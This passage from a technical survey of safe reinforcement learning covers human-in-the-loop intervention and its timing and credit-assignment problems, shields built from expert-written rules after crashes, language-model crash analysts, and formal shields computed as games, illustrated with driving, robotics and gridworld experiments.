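where t is the time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

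ρ was low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the overseer would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break, to teach the Blocker one simple rule. That is more than a year of eight-hour working days. Overseeing a safer agent in this way therefore takes more time, because the person has to watch longer for each example.

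More than 120 examples may also be necessary, because a classifier that lets through one catastrophic action in 40 would still have about a 5 percent chance of blocking 120 in a row.

Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, which lowers ρ, and calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. Seeking out catastrophes is safe only while someone is reliably blocking them or the agent is in a simulator. Calling the person selectively requires an algorithm that decides when to call. They point out that this algorithm must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it has to recognize an approaching danger that nobody has labeled yet.

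### Stepping in too late or too early

In the Atari tests, the overseer saw each action before the game carried it out. *MILE* (2025) points out that this is unrealistic for robots, which can't easily show an action without taking it. It models a person who compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and who steps in only if their own is enough better to justify the effort. Someone who expects too much of the robot will step in too late.

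People also need time to respond. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) assumes that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds, and in one task it allows up to 0.6. The car in the earlier braking example, which had to start braking 42 meters from an obstacle, travels 12 meters in 0.6 seconds. A person who waits until 42 meters to see whether it brakes will take over at 30 meters, which is too late. To prevent the crash, they have to decide by 54 meters, when a car that is going to brake in time looks the same as one that isn't. If they always intervene at that point, they will also stop many cars that would have braked in time.

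Early stops lose time, and a Blocker trained on them learns that holding speed at 54 meters is unsafe. They can also make the agent too cautious. In the simulated lander experiments in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the overseer could intervene at vertical speeds that the expert pilot also used, and the resulting policy approached the landing area more slowly than the expert did.

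An intervention can spoil a run that would have ended well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found this with language-model agents, and more detailed feedback could increase the number of spoiled runs as easily as the number of rescued ones. Suppose one run in 100 is heading for failure, and an overseer rescues 90 percent of those and spoils 2 percent of the rest. In 10,000 runs, the overseer rescues 90 and spoils 198. This may be worthwhile if each failure is a collision and each spoiled run is a delay, but not if both are only failed tasks.

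In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) saw late interventions without trying to produce them. Human experts supervised a simulated car, and several times an expert didn't react in time. Sometimes the expert saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. Other times the expert took control too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as the policy improves, because people come to trust it.

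People also step in for reasons unrelated to danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and they tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. A shield trained on such takeovers would learn to block slow actions as well as dangerous ones, and it would sometimes block an action that was better than the human's.

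The absence of an intervention is equally hard to interpret. Many learning methods treat it as approval, but the person may have been distracted or waiting. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions the assumption that it signals approval.

### Which steps get the blame

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path and heads for a tree until an expert takes over just before it would crash. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions a second, starts to drift at step 100, and is still drifting when the expert takes over at step 130. Any learning method needs a rule for handling steps 100 to 129.

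Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, learns from a person who watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. They argue that an attentive trainer largely removes the credit-assignment problem, because the trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it. It is still uncertain which recent action a key press refers to, so TAMER divides the credit or blame from each press among the preceding steps, using a probability distribution for how long the person takes to respond.

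In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each. Over the first five attempts, agents trained this way by nineteen people did better on average than two versions of a standard learning algorithm, one of which later caught up. In Tetris, where each action took more than a second and the trainers could judge it directly, agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Other algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

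For the drifting robot, the same distribution would put all the blame on steps 124 to 127. That is right if the person objected to something the robot did half a second before the press, but the drift began three seconds before it. The distribution accounts for the time between noticing a problem and pressing, but not the time it takes to notice. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behavior or delayed results for future work.

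A simpler approach is to mark a fixed number of steps before the takeover as bad. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats both the expert's takeovers and the stretches without them as feedback. Its driving system learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that in this method the bad states begin shortly before the takeover, because people react with a delay, and states without any intervention count as good. A window of five steps marks steps 125 to 129 of the drift as bad and leaves steps 100 to 124 as good, so training encourages most of the drift. A window of 30 steps marks the whole drift as bad, but if the robot had only started to drift at step 120, it would also mark 20 harmless steps as bad.

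### A penalty on the last step before a takeover

In reinforcement learning, the label doesn't have to fall on the step that caused the failure, because the value function can carry it back to earlier steps. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this property by giving the last step before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other step 0, so that the agent learns to avoid interventions. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but it would do better to avoid the situation.

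In simulation, they compared this with HG-DAgger, a method that copies the overseer's corrections. Scores are relative to a strong reference policy at 100, averaged over overseers of different skill:

| Task | Luo and colleagues | Same method, interventions at random | Copying the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 104 | 67 | 37 |
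| One-legged hopper | 109 | 91 | 49 |

When the overseer's skill on the hopper was 15 percent of the reference, the method still reached 108, while copying the corrections reached 25. The method only needs the overseer to recognize bad behavior, much as a person who can't drive well may still notice bad driving. On the pen task, the drop with random interventions shows that most of the information comes from when the overseer intervenes.

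But the simulated overseer had exceptionally good timing. It used a learned estimate of long-term reward to compare the agent's action with its own, and intervened with a probability of about 0.95 whenever its own was better by a set margin, so its objections came at the mistake itself. The results got worse as the estimate became less accurate. With a real person supervising a robot arm, the method learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95 percent of attempts, but a late correction does little harm in these tasks.

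If the person takes over every time the drifting robot comes close to the tree, only step 129 has a penalty. A robot that stays on the path then does no better than one that drifts and turns back one step before the person would have taken over. The agent thus learns when the person will take over. If that is well before the point of no return, the policy is safe but may still drift.

If the overseer always intervenes too late to prevent the crash, the penalty still propagates back to the action that caused it, but only over repeated crashes.

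### Asking the overseer how late they were

Zhu and colleagues ask the expert to rate how late each takeover was. The expert can do this after the run, on a scale of four levels:

1. The agent made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. It made a significant mistake, for example one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state and would have failed without an immediate intervention.
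4. It had already crashed, or the expert took control and couldn't prevent the failure.

The point of no return lies between levels 3 and 4, and someone reviewing a run afterward may be able to locate it there even if they couldn't during the run.

The algorithm compares stretches of 30 steps. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover at level 3, and another ended without a takeover under an overseer who would have stepped in at level 2. The first stretch must contain more error, so a network that assigns a cost to each step learns to give it the higher total. Steps common in both kinds of stretch should end up with a low cost, and steps typical of takeovers with most of the total. The comparisons alone constrain the costs too little, so the researchers also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise.

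They tested this with human experts on a simulated four-lane highway, with more than 2,200 interventions. A run failed if the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Method | Failed runs | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cost with the expert's delay ratings | 34% | 928 |
| Learned cost with less accurate ratings | 58% | 706 |
| Copying the corrections only | 85% | 510 |
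| Treating steps outside a 30-step window as good | 100% | 130 |

The bottom row adapts the method of Spencer and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues first marked all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, then tried marking only five steps as bad and everything else as good. Both performed poorly, which suggests that the 30 steps contain both good and bad actions. Even the version in the table drove the fastest and failed every time, because the expert reacted late and left many risky states without an intervention.

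The advantage was smaller in two other settings. At a roundabout, the new method failed in 24 percent of runs and the others in 30 to 40 percent. At an intersection, the new method failed in 40 percent and the others in 44 to 46 percent. Even on the highway, a third of the runs failed, so the method reduces the damage from late supervision but is far from preventing every catastrophe. It also ignores any mistake made more than 30 steps before the takeover.

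To isolate the effect of delay, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid to copy an overseer's corrections, using equally large data sets with low, average and high delay. The overseer was a program, because people can't control a humanoid well enough. As the delay increased, the average reward fell from 4,165 to 3,714 and then 3,343, and the failure rate tripled between low and high delay.

### When a rescue makes the mistake look good

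A successful rescue can also make the algorithm assign credit to the wrong steps. If the person steers the drifting robot back to the path and it reaches its destination, the run ends in success, and an ordinary learning algorithm gives some of the credit to steps 100 to 129.

This can happen even without a reward for success. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) give the blocked action a value of −1 and the person's action in the same state a value of +1. The value of every other step is the discounted value of the best action at the next step. At step 130 the best action is the person's, so step 129 gets a value just below +1, and the steps before it get slightly less. If the network fits these targets exactly, the blocked action is the only one in the drift with a negative value. The method still trained a four-legged robot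 to follow a person, and a wheeled robot to move forward without collisions and stop when someone jumped in front of it, in 15 minutes each. Blocking one action may be enough when the danger can be avoided locally.

In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct the values of the steps before a person takes over from the robot. They train a network on 20 successful demonstrations per task to estimate how far the task has progressed. In a run where a person took over, they find the earlier step at which estimated progress starts to fall, and reduce the value of the steps from there until progress recovers or the person takes over. The reduction equals how much higher the algorithm still rates the robot's action than the person's at the moment of takeover. If the algorithm already rates the person's action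 higher, the values stay the same.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 58.0 percent with a standard method to 82.5 percent, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1 to 32.3 percent. The correction is weakest at the start of the faulty stretch and strongest at its end, because Liu and colleagues consider the evidence against the early steps weaker. This makes sense when a robot hesitates and can still recover. It is unsuitable when the robot makes a mistake it cannot recover from, because the action that caused the failure comes first and would get the smallest correction.

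*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by assigning less credit. After a run with interventions, only the robot's own steps after the last one are labeled "success" or "failure". The robot learns to copy the person's actions, but its own steps before them get no label, so the drift is neither rewarded nor penalized. On three two-armed tasks, such as packing a paper bag, the original robot policy succeeded 36, 44 and 12 percent of the time. These rates rose to 60, 78 and 22 percent after a first round of training, and the best later version reached 92, 88 and 38 percent. The method also changes how it weighs the robot's steps, so the gains don't measure the effect of the labeling rule alone.

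### Marking the point of no return, and automating the overseer

An algorithm can ask the person to mark where the situation became unrecoverable, instead of inferring it from the takeover. *ReF-HIL* (2026) has people supervising a robot mark unrecoverable states, and uses these marks as fixed targets for the robot's value estimates. If an algorithm learns values backward from outcomes, the marks mean that the penalty doesn't have to spread slowly back through the dead-end states. The marks depend on the person's judgment, and it is easier to judge that a state is unrecoverable when an object has fallen off the table than when a car is approaching a bend.

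Other researchers use a program instead of a person to watch the agent. *UniIntervene* (2026) tracks the estimated value of the robot's situation and starts a recovery movement when the recent trend indicates trouble. This suits failures that develop gradually. When a single action takes the agent into a dead-end state, the value drops in one step, and a program that waits for a sustained decline reacts too late.

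Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns during training when to step in, how to help and when to hand back control. It also regularly lets the robot work unassisted for a while to measure its progress, which constant help would hide. On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the robot succeeded in 89.67 percent of attempts, with a human intervention rate of 0.77 percent. A standard method with a human overseer succeeded in 83.67 percent, with an intervention rate of 54.03 percent. The saving in labor is large, but failing at a task like folding a towel does little harm, and a person was still on hand to override the robot for safety.

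## Learning safety rules from accidents that experts have analysed

An overseer has to judge an action before its consequences appear, whereas someone who studies the record after a crash knows how the run ended and can replay it as often as necessary. The two shields that Shperberg and colleagues proposed in 2022 rely on this hindsight. In their experiments, the shields start with no bans and add some after each catastrophe, so an agent has to make each kind of mistake once before its shield can prevent it.

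### A table of mistakes

The first shield is a table that stores each catastrophic state-action pair and bans it from then on. The bans don't depend on the agent's task, so the agent can keep the table when its goal changes, and other agents can use it too.

The method needs three assumptions:

1. The world is discrete, like the squares of a board, so that the agent can return to exactly the same state.
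2. The common mistakes are few enough to store in memory.
3. After each action, the agent learns whether that action was catastrophic.

Memory use is the easiest of these to reduce. Shperberg and colleagues suggest deleting entries that rarely come up, although the agent could then repeat those mistakes. They also suggest a *Bloom filter*, a compact way of storing a set that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. A shield built on it would block every known mistake, but occasionally a safe action too.

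The third assumption removes the problem of finding the root cause. Shperberg and colleagues call it strong and defend it in two ways. If the agent runs in a simulator, a program can search backward from the accident for the action that caused it. If accidents are rare, experts can look for the cause, as they already do for aircraft and self-driving car accidents. Both methods provide the label after the crash, which is soon enough to update a table. The experiments test neither method, because the simulated world provides the correct label immediately.

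### Crossing the lava

That world is LavaGrid, the grid in which some tiles may be lava. The start, the goal and the walls never change, but which tiles are lava can change from run to run, and lava is most likely to lie along the best route. About 94 percent of runs have no lava. The rest are drawn from about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, of which a few are fairly common and nearly all are extremely rare.

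The agent can't see the lava. It receives a code that identifies the arrangement, and has to step on a tile to find out whether it is deadly under that code. The researchers designed it this way because they didn't want the agent to transfer lessons between tiles, since lava on one tile might stand for a dog running into the road and lava on the next for a patch of ice.

Reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into lava costs 1,000. The researchers added the table to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm, and compared it with plain PPO and three algorithms designed for safety. They ran each one five times:

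| Algorithm | How it deals with mistakes | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the table | bans each mistake after the first time | the best route, quickly |
| PPO | learns from the penalty alone | mostly to stay where it was; in some runs, the best route |
| CPO | keeps the expected cost of mistakes below a limit | a good route, but not the best, and more slowly |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts the penalty until the cost meets a limit | a poor policy with a negative return |
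| WCSAC | judges actions by the worst outcomes | almost never to move |

An agent that can't tell the arrangements apart has good reason to stay where it is. If lava lay on its route in only 2 percent of runs, crossing would earn an average of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 points per run and lose 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that this is why plain PPO stopped moving, since it was penalised for the same mistake again and again. The agent with the table was penalised once per mistake, so it could go on exploring.

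WCSAC made mistakes at a lower rate than the agent with the table, but only because it stood still and so never stepped into lava. The table can't prevent the first mistake in each arrangement, and there are so many arrangements that the agent kept meeting new ones. Its mistake rate still fell steadily because the common arrangements entered the table early.

In a second experiment, ten agents each faced its own sequence of arrangements, like a fleet of cars in one city. Agents sharing one table learned the best route about ten times faster than agents that each kept their own, and made fewer mistakes as a group. Agents without tables didn't learn even a reasonably good route. In a third experiment, the goal could be in any of three corners. The agent with the table learned the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while every other algorithm learned not to move.

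### From single pairs to rules

A table of exact states does not work for driving, so in their second paper Shperberg and colleagues replace the stored pairs with rules. They also no longer assume that the agent learns which action was the mistake. After a crash, the program sends the whole trajectory to a *Mistake Analysis Entity*, a person or program that identifies the mistake and returns one or more rules. Each rule is a small shield, and the car may not take any action that a collected rule forbids.

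The new rules have to meet two conditions:

1. At least one of them forbids the mistake.
2. None of them forbids a safe action in any state.

In the example of the car that held 20 meters per second until it hit a stationary obstacle, suppose the analyst has correctly traced the crash to the decision made 42 meters away. A rule against holding exactly that speed at exactly that distance meets both conditions but prevents almost no crashes. A rule that requires full braking from 42 meters onward, at any speed, is too weak for a car doing 25 meters per second, which would still hit the obstacle at about 14 meters per second. It is also too strict for a car doing 10 meters per second, which can stop in 10 meters, so it violates the second condition. A rule that compares the remaining distance with the stopping distance at the car's current speed works for all three speeds.

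The last rule prevents a family of crashes after the analyst has studied only one. Shperberg and colleagues call such a family an *equivalence class*. Two mistakes belong to the same class if the rules the analyst would return after either one also forbid the other. The classes therefore depend on the analyst as well as on the world. An analyst who writes the first rule puts each combination of speed and distance in its own class and must study a separate crash for each.

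The researchers expect the work of writing rules to shrink quickly, because the rule written after each crash prevents a class of mistakes and new kinds become rarer. They also argue that writing a rule against one observed mistake is easier than foreseeing every mistake.

### Twenty-eight rules for a simulated road

They tested the method in a driving simulator with six scenarios: driving on a highway, merging, letting another vehicle merge, turning left at an intersection, driving on a two-way road and making a U-turn. Each run used a randomly chosen scenario and varied the other vehicles' positions, speeds and behavior. The car received its own position, speed and heading, those of the ten nearest vehicles, and the location of obstacles. It could take five actions: speed up or slow down by 5 meters per second, move one lane to the left or right, or keep its current speed and lane.

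Training paused whenever the car crashed. One of the researchers received the trajectory and a video, worked out what had gone wrong, and wrote rules as Python code or logical expressions before training resumed. One rule forbids a car from accelerating behind another if doing so would lead to a collision when the front car brakes immediately and the rear car starts braking one step later.

The mistakes fell into five main classes:

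- hitting the vehicle in front, which was the most common
- hitting another vehicle while changing lanes
- hitting an oncoming vehicle
- hitting an object on the road
- braking so that the vehicle behind, unable to stop in time, ran into the car

The expert wrote 28 rules in all across five training runs, and each run needed between 24 and 26 of them. The expert added most of these within the first 40,000 steps and about four per run later, after rarer crashes. The car's collision rate quickly fell to almost zero, and the car learned faster than with plain PPO and ended with a better policy.

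The other methods did worse on most tasks. The table performed the same as plain PPO because the car almost never visited the same state twice. A neural network meant to generalize from unsafe actions without an expert beat plain PPO on most tasks but did not beat the rules. Adding a very large penalty for crashes sometimes made plain PPO worse. CPO matched the rules on the highway but had the lowest return at the intersection, and on the two-way road it converged to a policy that always collided with oncoming traffic.

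When ten cars trained at the same time, sharing the rules cut total collisions almost tenfold compared with keeping a separate set for each car. This is roughly what one would expect if one crash is enough to learn to avoid each class of mistake, because cars with separate rules would each have to crash once. Sharing had sped up task learning in LavaGrid, but it didn't here, because learning to drive took much longer than collecting the rules.

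### Braking as the mistake

The last of the five classes is unusual because braking is normally the remedy. Shperberg and colleagues note that the car isn't to blame when the vehicle behind runs into it, but should still avoid the collision if it can. For a shield, braking is unsafe in any state where it leads to a crash that another action would have avoided, regardless of who is liable.

Two safety rules can conflict. Suppose a slower vehicle is close ahead and another is close behind. The rule against hitting the vehicle in front forbids speeding up or keeping the same speed, and the rule against being hit from behind forbids slowing down. If vehicles also occupy both neighboring lanes, every action is forbidden. In the experiments, the program then picked one of the forbidden actions at random, which could mean accelerating into the vehicle in front. Shperberg and colleagues write that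 such a choice should take account of the force of the impact, ethics and the law, but they leave this to future work.

If both rules are correct, the car is in a dead-end state, and the mistake was an earlier decision that let it become boxed in. To prevent the crash, the expert would need another rule, such as leaving more room ahead whenever someone is following closely. An expert who looked only at the last few seconds could easily miss the earlier mistake.

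### What the expert has to get right

Shperberg and colleagues say their shield guarantees that the agent never repeats a mistake. The filter does guarantee this once the rule exists, but the two conditions don't ensure that the expert has identified the root-cause action. No action is safe in a dead-end state, so a rule against any action there forbids nothing safe. After the bus crash, an expert could ban the last moment of hard braking, which would make the next crash worse, and still meet both conditions.

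A person, rather than the algorithm, therefore does the credit assignment. In the highway study, that person had an easier job than a crash investigator would, because the record was complete, there was a video, and the analyst was one of the researchers. The time between a mistake and its consequences was probably also short. *ADRD* (2025), by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, uses a version of this simulator in which the car makes one decision per second. At that rate, a car that needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second makes two more decisions after its mistake, compared with 20 in the earlier example with ten decisions per second.

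The second condition is also hard to check, because it covers every state that could arise. Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that experts can violate it and accept this if banning the safe actions reduces reward only slightly. Another crash reveals when a rule is too narrow, but a rule that is too broad just makes the cars drive worse than they could, which is easier to miss.

The method uses the expert's time efficiently because an analyst works only after a crash, and so has less to do as the agent gets safer, whereas an overseer who blocks actions has to watch for more hours. However, the agent must crash at least once for each class of mistakes, so the method can't meet a standard that forbids even one catastrophe unless the crashes happen in a simulator and the simulated mistakes match the real ones. If a fleet of agents shares the rules, these crashes need to happen only once for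 the whole fleet.

### Repairing programs from demonstrations

Shperberg and colleagues left building an automated analyst to future work. They suggested *program synthesis*, in which a computer writes a program that fits a set of examples, as a promising approach. They cited *Iterative Program Synthesis for Adaptable Social Navigation* (Holtz, Andrews and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to correct a robot that moves through hallways among people. The robot's policy is a short, readable program that chooses whether to stop, head for its goal, follow a person or pass one, based on conditions such as whether the nearest person is more than 2 meters away.

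To correct the robot, a person demonstrates what it should have done. The algorithm then runs the existing program on every demonstration and counts how often each condition gives the right result. It treats conditions that score too low as faulty and first tries to fix them by changing their numbers, for example from 2 meters to 1.5. If that isn't enough, it adds an "and" clause to a condition that holds too often, or an "or" clause to one that doesn't hold often enough.

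The test of the repair used a closed door, which the original programs had never encountered. Two versions of the robot, one polite and one in a hurry, succeeded in 2 and 7 percent of simulated runs before the repair, and in 100 and 84 percent after it. In ten trials in a real hallway, both versions' success rates rose from 0 to 100 percent.

The algorithm locates a fault in the program only after a person has located the mistake in the run. In the simulator, the person can interrupt the robot, rewind to an earlier moment and show which action it should have taken there. An automated analyst would have to do this rewinding itself. The repaired program fits as many of the demonstrations as possible, but not necessarily all of them, so a corrected mistake can return.

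### Repairing the assumptions behind a shield

Some crashes happen because the world doesn't behave as the designer expected, even though every rule was sensible. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites the shield in such cases. An expert first writes down, in temporal logic, what the system must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. In one example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, which could explode. The expert assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

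When high water and methane do occur together, a monitor detects that an assumption has failed. To repair the specification, the program first weakens the assumption just enough to allow what happened, then checks whether the system can still meet all its requirements. Here it can't, so the program also weakens a requirement, and the pump now has to run in high water only if there is no methane. A new shield is then generated from the revised specification.

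Over 10 training runs, the agent with this shield obeyed the revised requirements in every test episode, while agents with fixed shields built on the original requirements never did. It scored −765, compared with −747 for a fixed shield that enforced both original requirements and −669 for one that dropped the requirement to pump in high water. In the video game Seaquest, the researchers made the submarine's oxygen run out twice as fast as the shield assumed. Agents always ran out of oxygen with the old shield but never with the repaired one. The average score fell from 225 in training to 59, partly because there was less time to collect points.

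This method finds the fault without searching back through the run, because a failed assumption shows up the moment it stops holding. That doesn't help when the assumptions hold and the agent made a bad decision long before the crash. The program always finds a specification the system can meet, dropping requirements if necessary. In the pump example, someone has to judge that an explosion is worse than a flood, otherwise the program could just as easily drop the methane rule. Georgescu and colleagues list two other limits, the need for a finite set of discrete states and the computing time for large specifications.

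With an accurate model of the environment, a program can compute safety rules without needing accidents to learn from. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program generates such a model automatically from a grid with lava much like LavaGrid, except that the agent can slip. It then computes the risk of every state-action pair and removes those above a limit, for example 0.001. The shielded agents earned high rewards early with only a few violations, while an agent without a shield kept stepping into the lava throughout training. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) covers cases where no model is available. Its program learns a model from recorded runs, builds a shield from it, lets the agent collect more runs under that shield and repeats the process. Both approaches find causes by calculating over the model, so errors in a learned model can make the shield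 wrong.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can read a crash report and propose a rule, much as the researcher did in the highway study. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) gave a language model the smaller task of correcting individual actions. They trained a simulated cleaning robot and used a *model checker*, a program that computes exact probabilities from a model of the world, to list the state-action pairs that led directly to a failure. GPT-4 Turbo received each pair with a description of the task, explained what had gone wrong and suggested a different action. The researchers built these actions into the policy and recomputed the failure probabilities. For comparison, they also tried the policy's own second choice in each state.

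| Failure | Original policy | Language model, task described in words | Language model, task described in code | Policy's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery runs out | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Wrong charging | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Wrong change of room | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Wrong idling | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The language model clearly beat the second choice only on the battery. Even there, the robot failed 41 percent of the time, and only about three quarters of the 44 explanations that the researchers checked were sensible. A more specific description of the task lowered the failure rate to 26.5 percent, so the result depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Gross and Spieker state that their method repairs only mistakes that the robot can correct one state before the failure. The method is a better-informed version of the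 rule that bans the last action.

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) looks further back in the record of a collision or traffic violation by Apollo, an open-source driving program. The system finds the violation and the *near miss*, which is the first moment the car comes within a set margin of breaking the rule. With a speed limit of 60 km/h and a margin of 5, the near miss is the moment the car reaches 55 km/h. GPT-4 Turbo receives a picture of each moment and some text, and writes a general instruction, such as to slow to 30 km/h at a junction when the light is green and there is an obstacle within 20 meters. The researchers then rerun the scenario to test the instruction.

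They tried this on eight scenarios in which Apollo regularly broke a rule, and generated 20 repairs for each. Between 15 and 100 percent of the repairs worked, depending on the scenario, with 30 and 50 percent working in the two scenarios that had collisions. Each repair costs about 8 cents, so it is cheap to keep trying until one passes. The chosen instructions prevented the violation in every rerun, and the researchers report that the instructions didn't harm driving in normal scenarios.

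The choice of near-miss moment made a large difference. The system repaired four of the eight scenarios with a margin of 1, seven with 10, and all eight with 15, but only six at 20 and above. The system misses the cause if it looks too late, and looking too early can apparently mislead the model. The researchers picked 15 because it worked best on these same scenarios, so another set might need a different value.

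The near miss may also come after a crash has become unavoidable. In the collision scenarios, the margin is the distance to the nearest object, and a car that needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second can't stop in time once it is 15 meters from an obstacle. The method can still work because the language model writes a rule about how to drive in such situations instead of banning the action taken at that moment. After one crash, in which the car failed to give way on a green light, the model wrote a useful rule about keeping a greater distance from other vehicles and an irrelevant one about red lights. A simulation can't show that a rule is unnecessary if the rule does no harm.

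Sun and colleagues also cite ACAV, an earlier tool that uses causal analysis to shorten accident records. It shortened them by 62 percent and correctly identified the causal events in about 94 percent of a set of generated accidents.

The closest counterpart to the highway study is the work of Zeng and colleagues, who used the same simulator and the same five actions. One copy of a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) writes driving tactics, and a second copy turns them into a program. After a collision, a third copy reads the recent movements of all the vehicles, decides whether the tactics or the code was at fault, and suggests changes. The researchers measured how many seconds the car drove safely, averaged over 20 random highway scenes:

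| Traffic | PPO | DiLu | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, normal | 10.9 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| 5 lanes, dense | 8.6 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| 6 lanes, very dense | 5.5 | 10.1 | 13.6 |

DiLu, an earlier system, asks a language model for every decision, which took 12 to 14 seconds each time. The program written in advance takes less than a millionth of a second per decision, but it drove safely for only about 14 seconds on average in the heaviest traffic. The human expert's rules brought collisions almost to zero, though the two results aren't directly comparable, because the traffic was different and Zeng and colleagues trained PPO for only 90,000 steps. The difference in design may also matter. The human expert's rules accumulate, so an old ban stays in force, whereas the language model rewrites the whole program after a collision and nothing prevents it from dropping a safeguard added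 after an earlier crash.

### Testing a correction by removing it

A researcher with a simulator can also check an analyst's conclusion by removing the correction. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a driving policy with an added network that corrects the car's planned path only when needed, then returns control to the policy. In a scenario from real driving logs that the network had not trained on, the original policy braked hard and still collided with a vehicle from the side. With the corrections, the car avoided the collision.

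The researchers then removed the corrections one at a time. When they removed either the first or the second, the crash happened again, so both pass the but-for test. A record of the successful run alone would not have shown this, because any of its several corrections might have been unnecessary. No single ban would have been enough here, because the original policy had to change its behavior at two separate moments.

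## Safety limits set before any accident

A rule that forbids collisions can be written before any crash happens. In temporal logic it is G(not collision), where G means "at every moment". It covers every kind of crash, including kinds nobody has seen yet, whereas an expert who writes a rule after each crash must see each kind at least once.

A program has to check each action against the safety rule, but searching every possible sequence of actions takes too much computation. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers ten accelerations along the road and ten across it, which makes 100 actions per step and 100ᵀ sequences over T steps. At ten steps a second, one second of driving has 10²⁰ sequences, before counting what other drivers might do. A table prepared in advance would also be too large. The paper describes each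 of the other vehicles by six numbers, so even with only ten values per number, four vehicles have 10²⁴ possible arrangements.

To turn a ban on collisions into a rule that a car can follow, somebody has to find a boundary well before the collision. An agent inside the boundary must always have an action that keeps it inside, and a program must be able to check one action at a time against the boundary. The car then has to look only one step ahead. The boundary can come from a calculation, a formula or the agent's own experience.

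### Computing a shield as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* uses the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car must slow down long before the edge, while nothing unusual has happened yet. To find out how early, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings. Their program needs the safety rule written in temporal logic and an *abstraction*, a simplified description of everything the surroundings might do. It then uses backward induction. It starts by marking the states in which the rule is broken, then repeatedly marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the surroundings can respond in a way that leads to a marked state. The unmarked states form the *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if every possible response to it keeps the agent in that region.

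One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. While a valve is open, up to 2 liters per second flow in, and up to 1 liter per second flows out at any time. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The rule contains only these limits, but the resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Within three seconds 6 liters could flow in and none out, so opening the valve at 94 liters could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 liters, because 3 liters could drain while the valve is closed. The calculation finds these unsafe actions in advance for every state, whereas after an overflow an engineer would have to trace the cause back to the moment the valve opened.

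Such a shield can be small because it can ignore whatever doesn't affect safety. In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, and its shield tracked only which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, or 20 steps of travel. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end.

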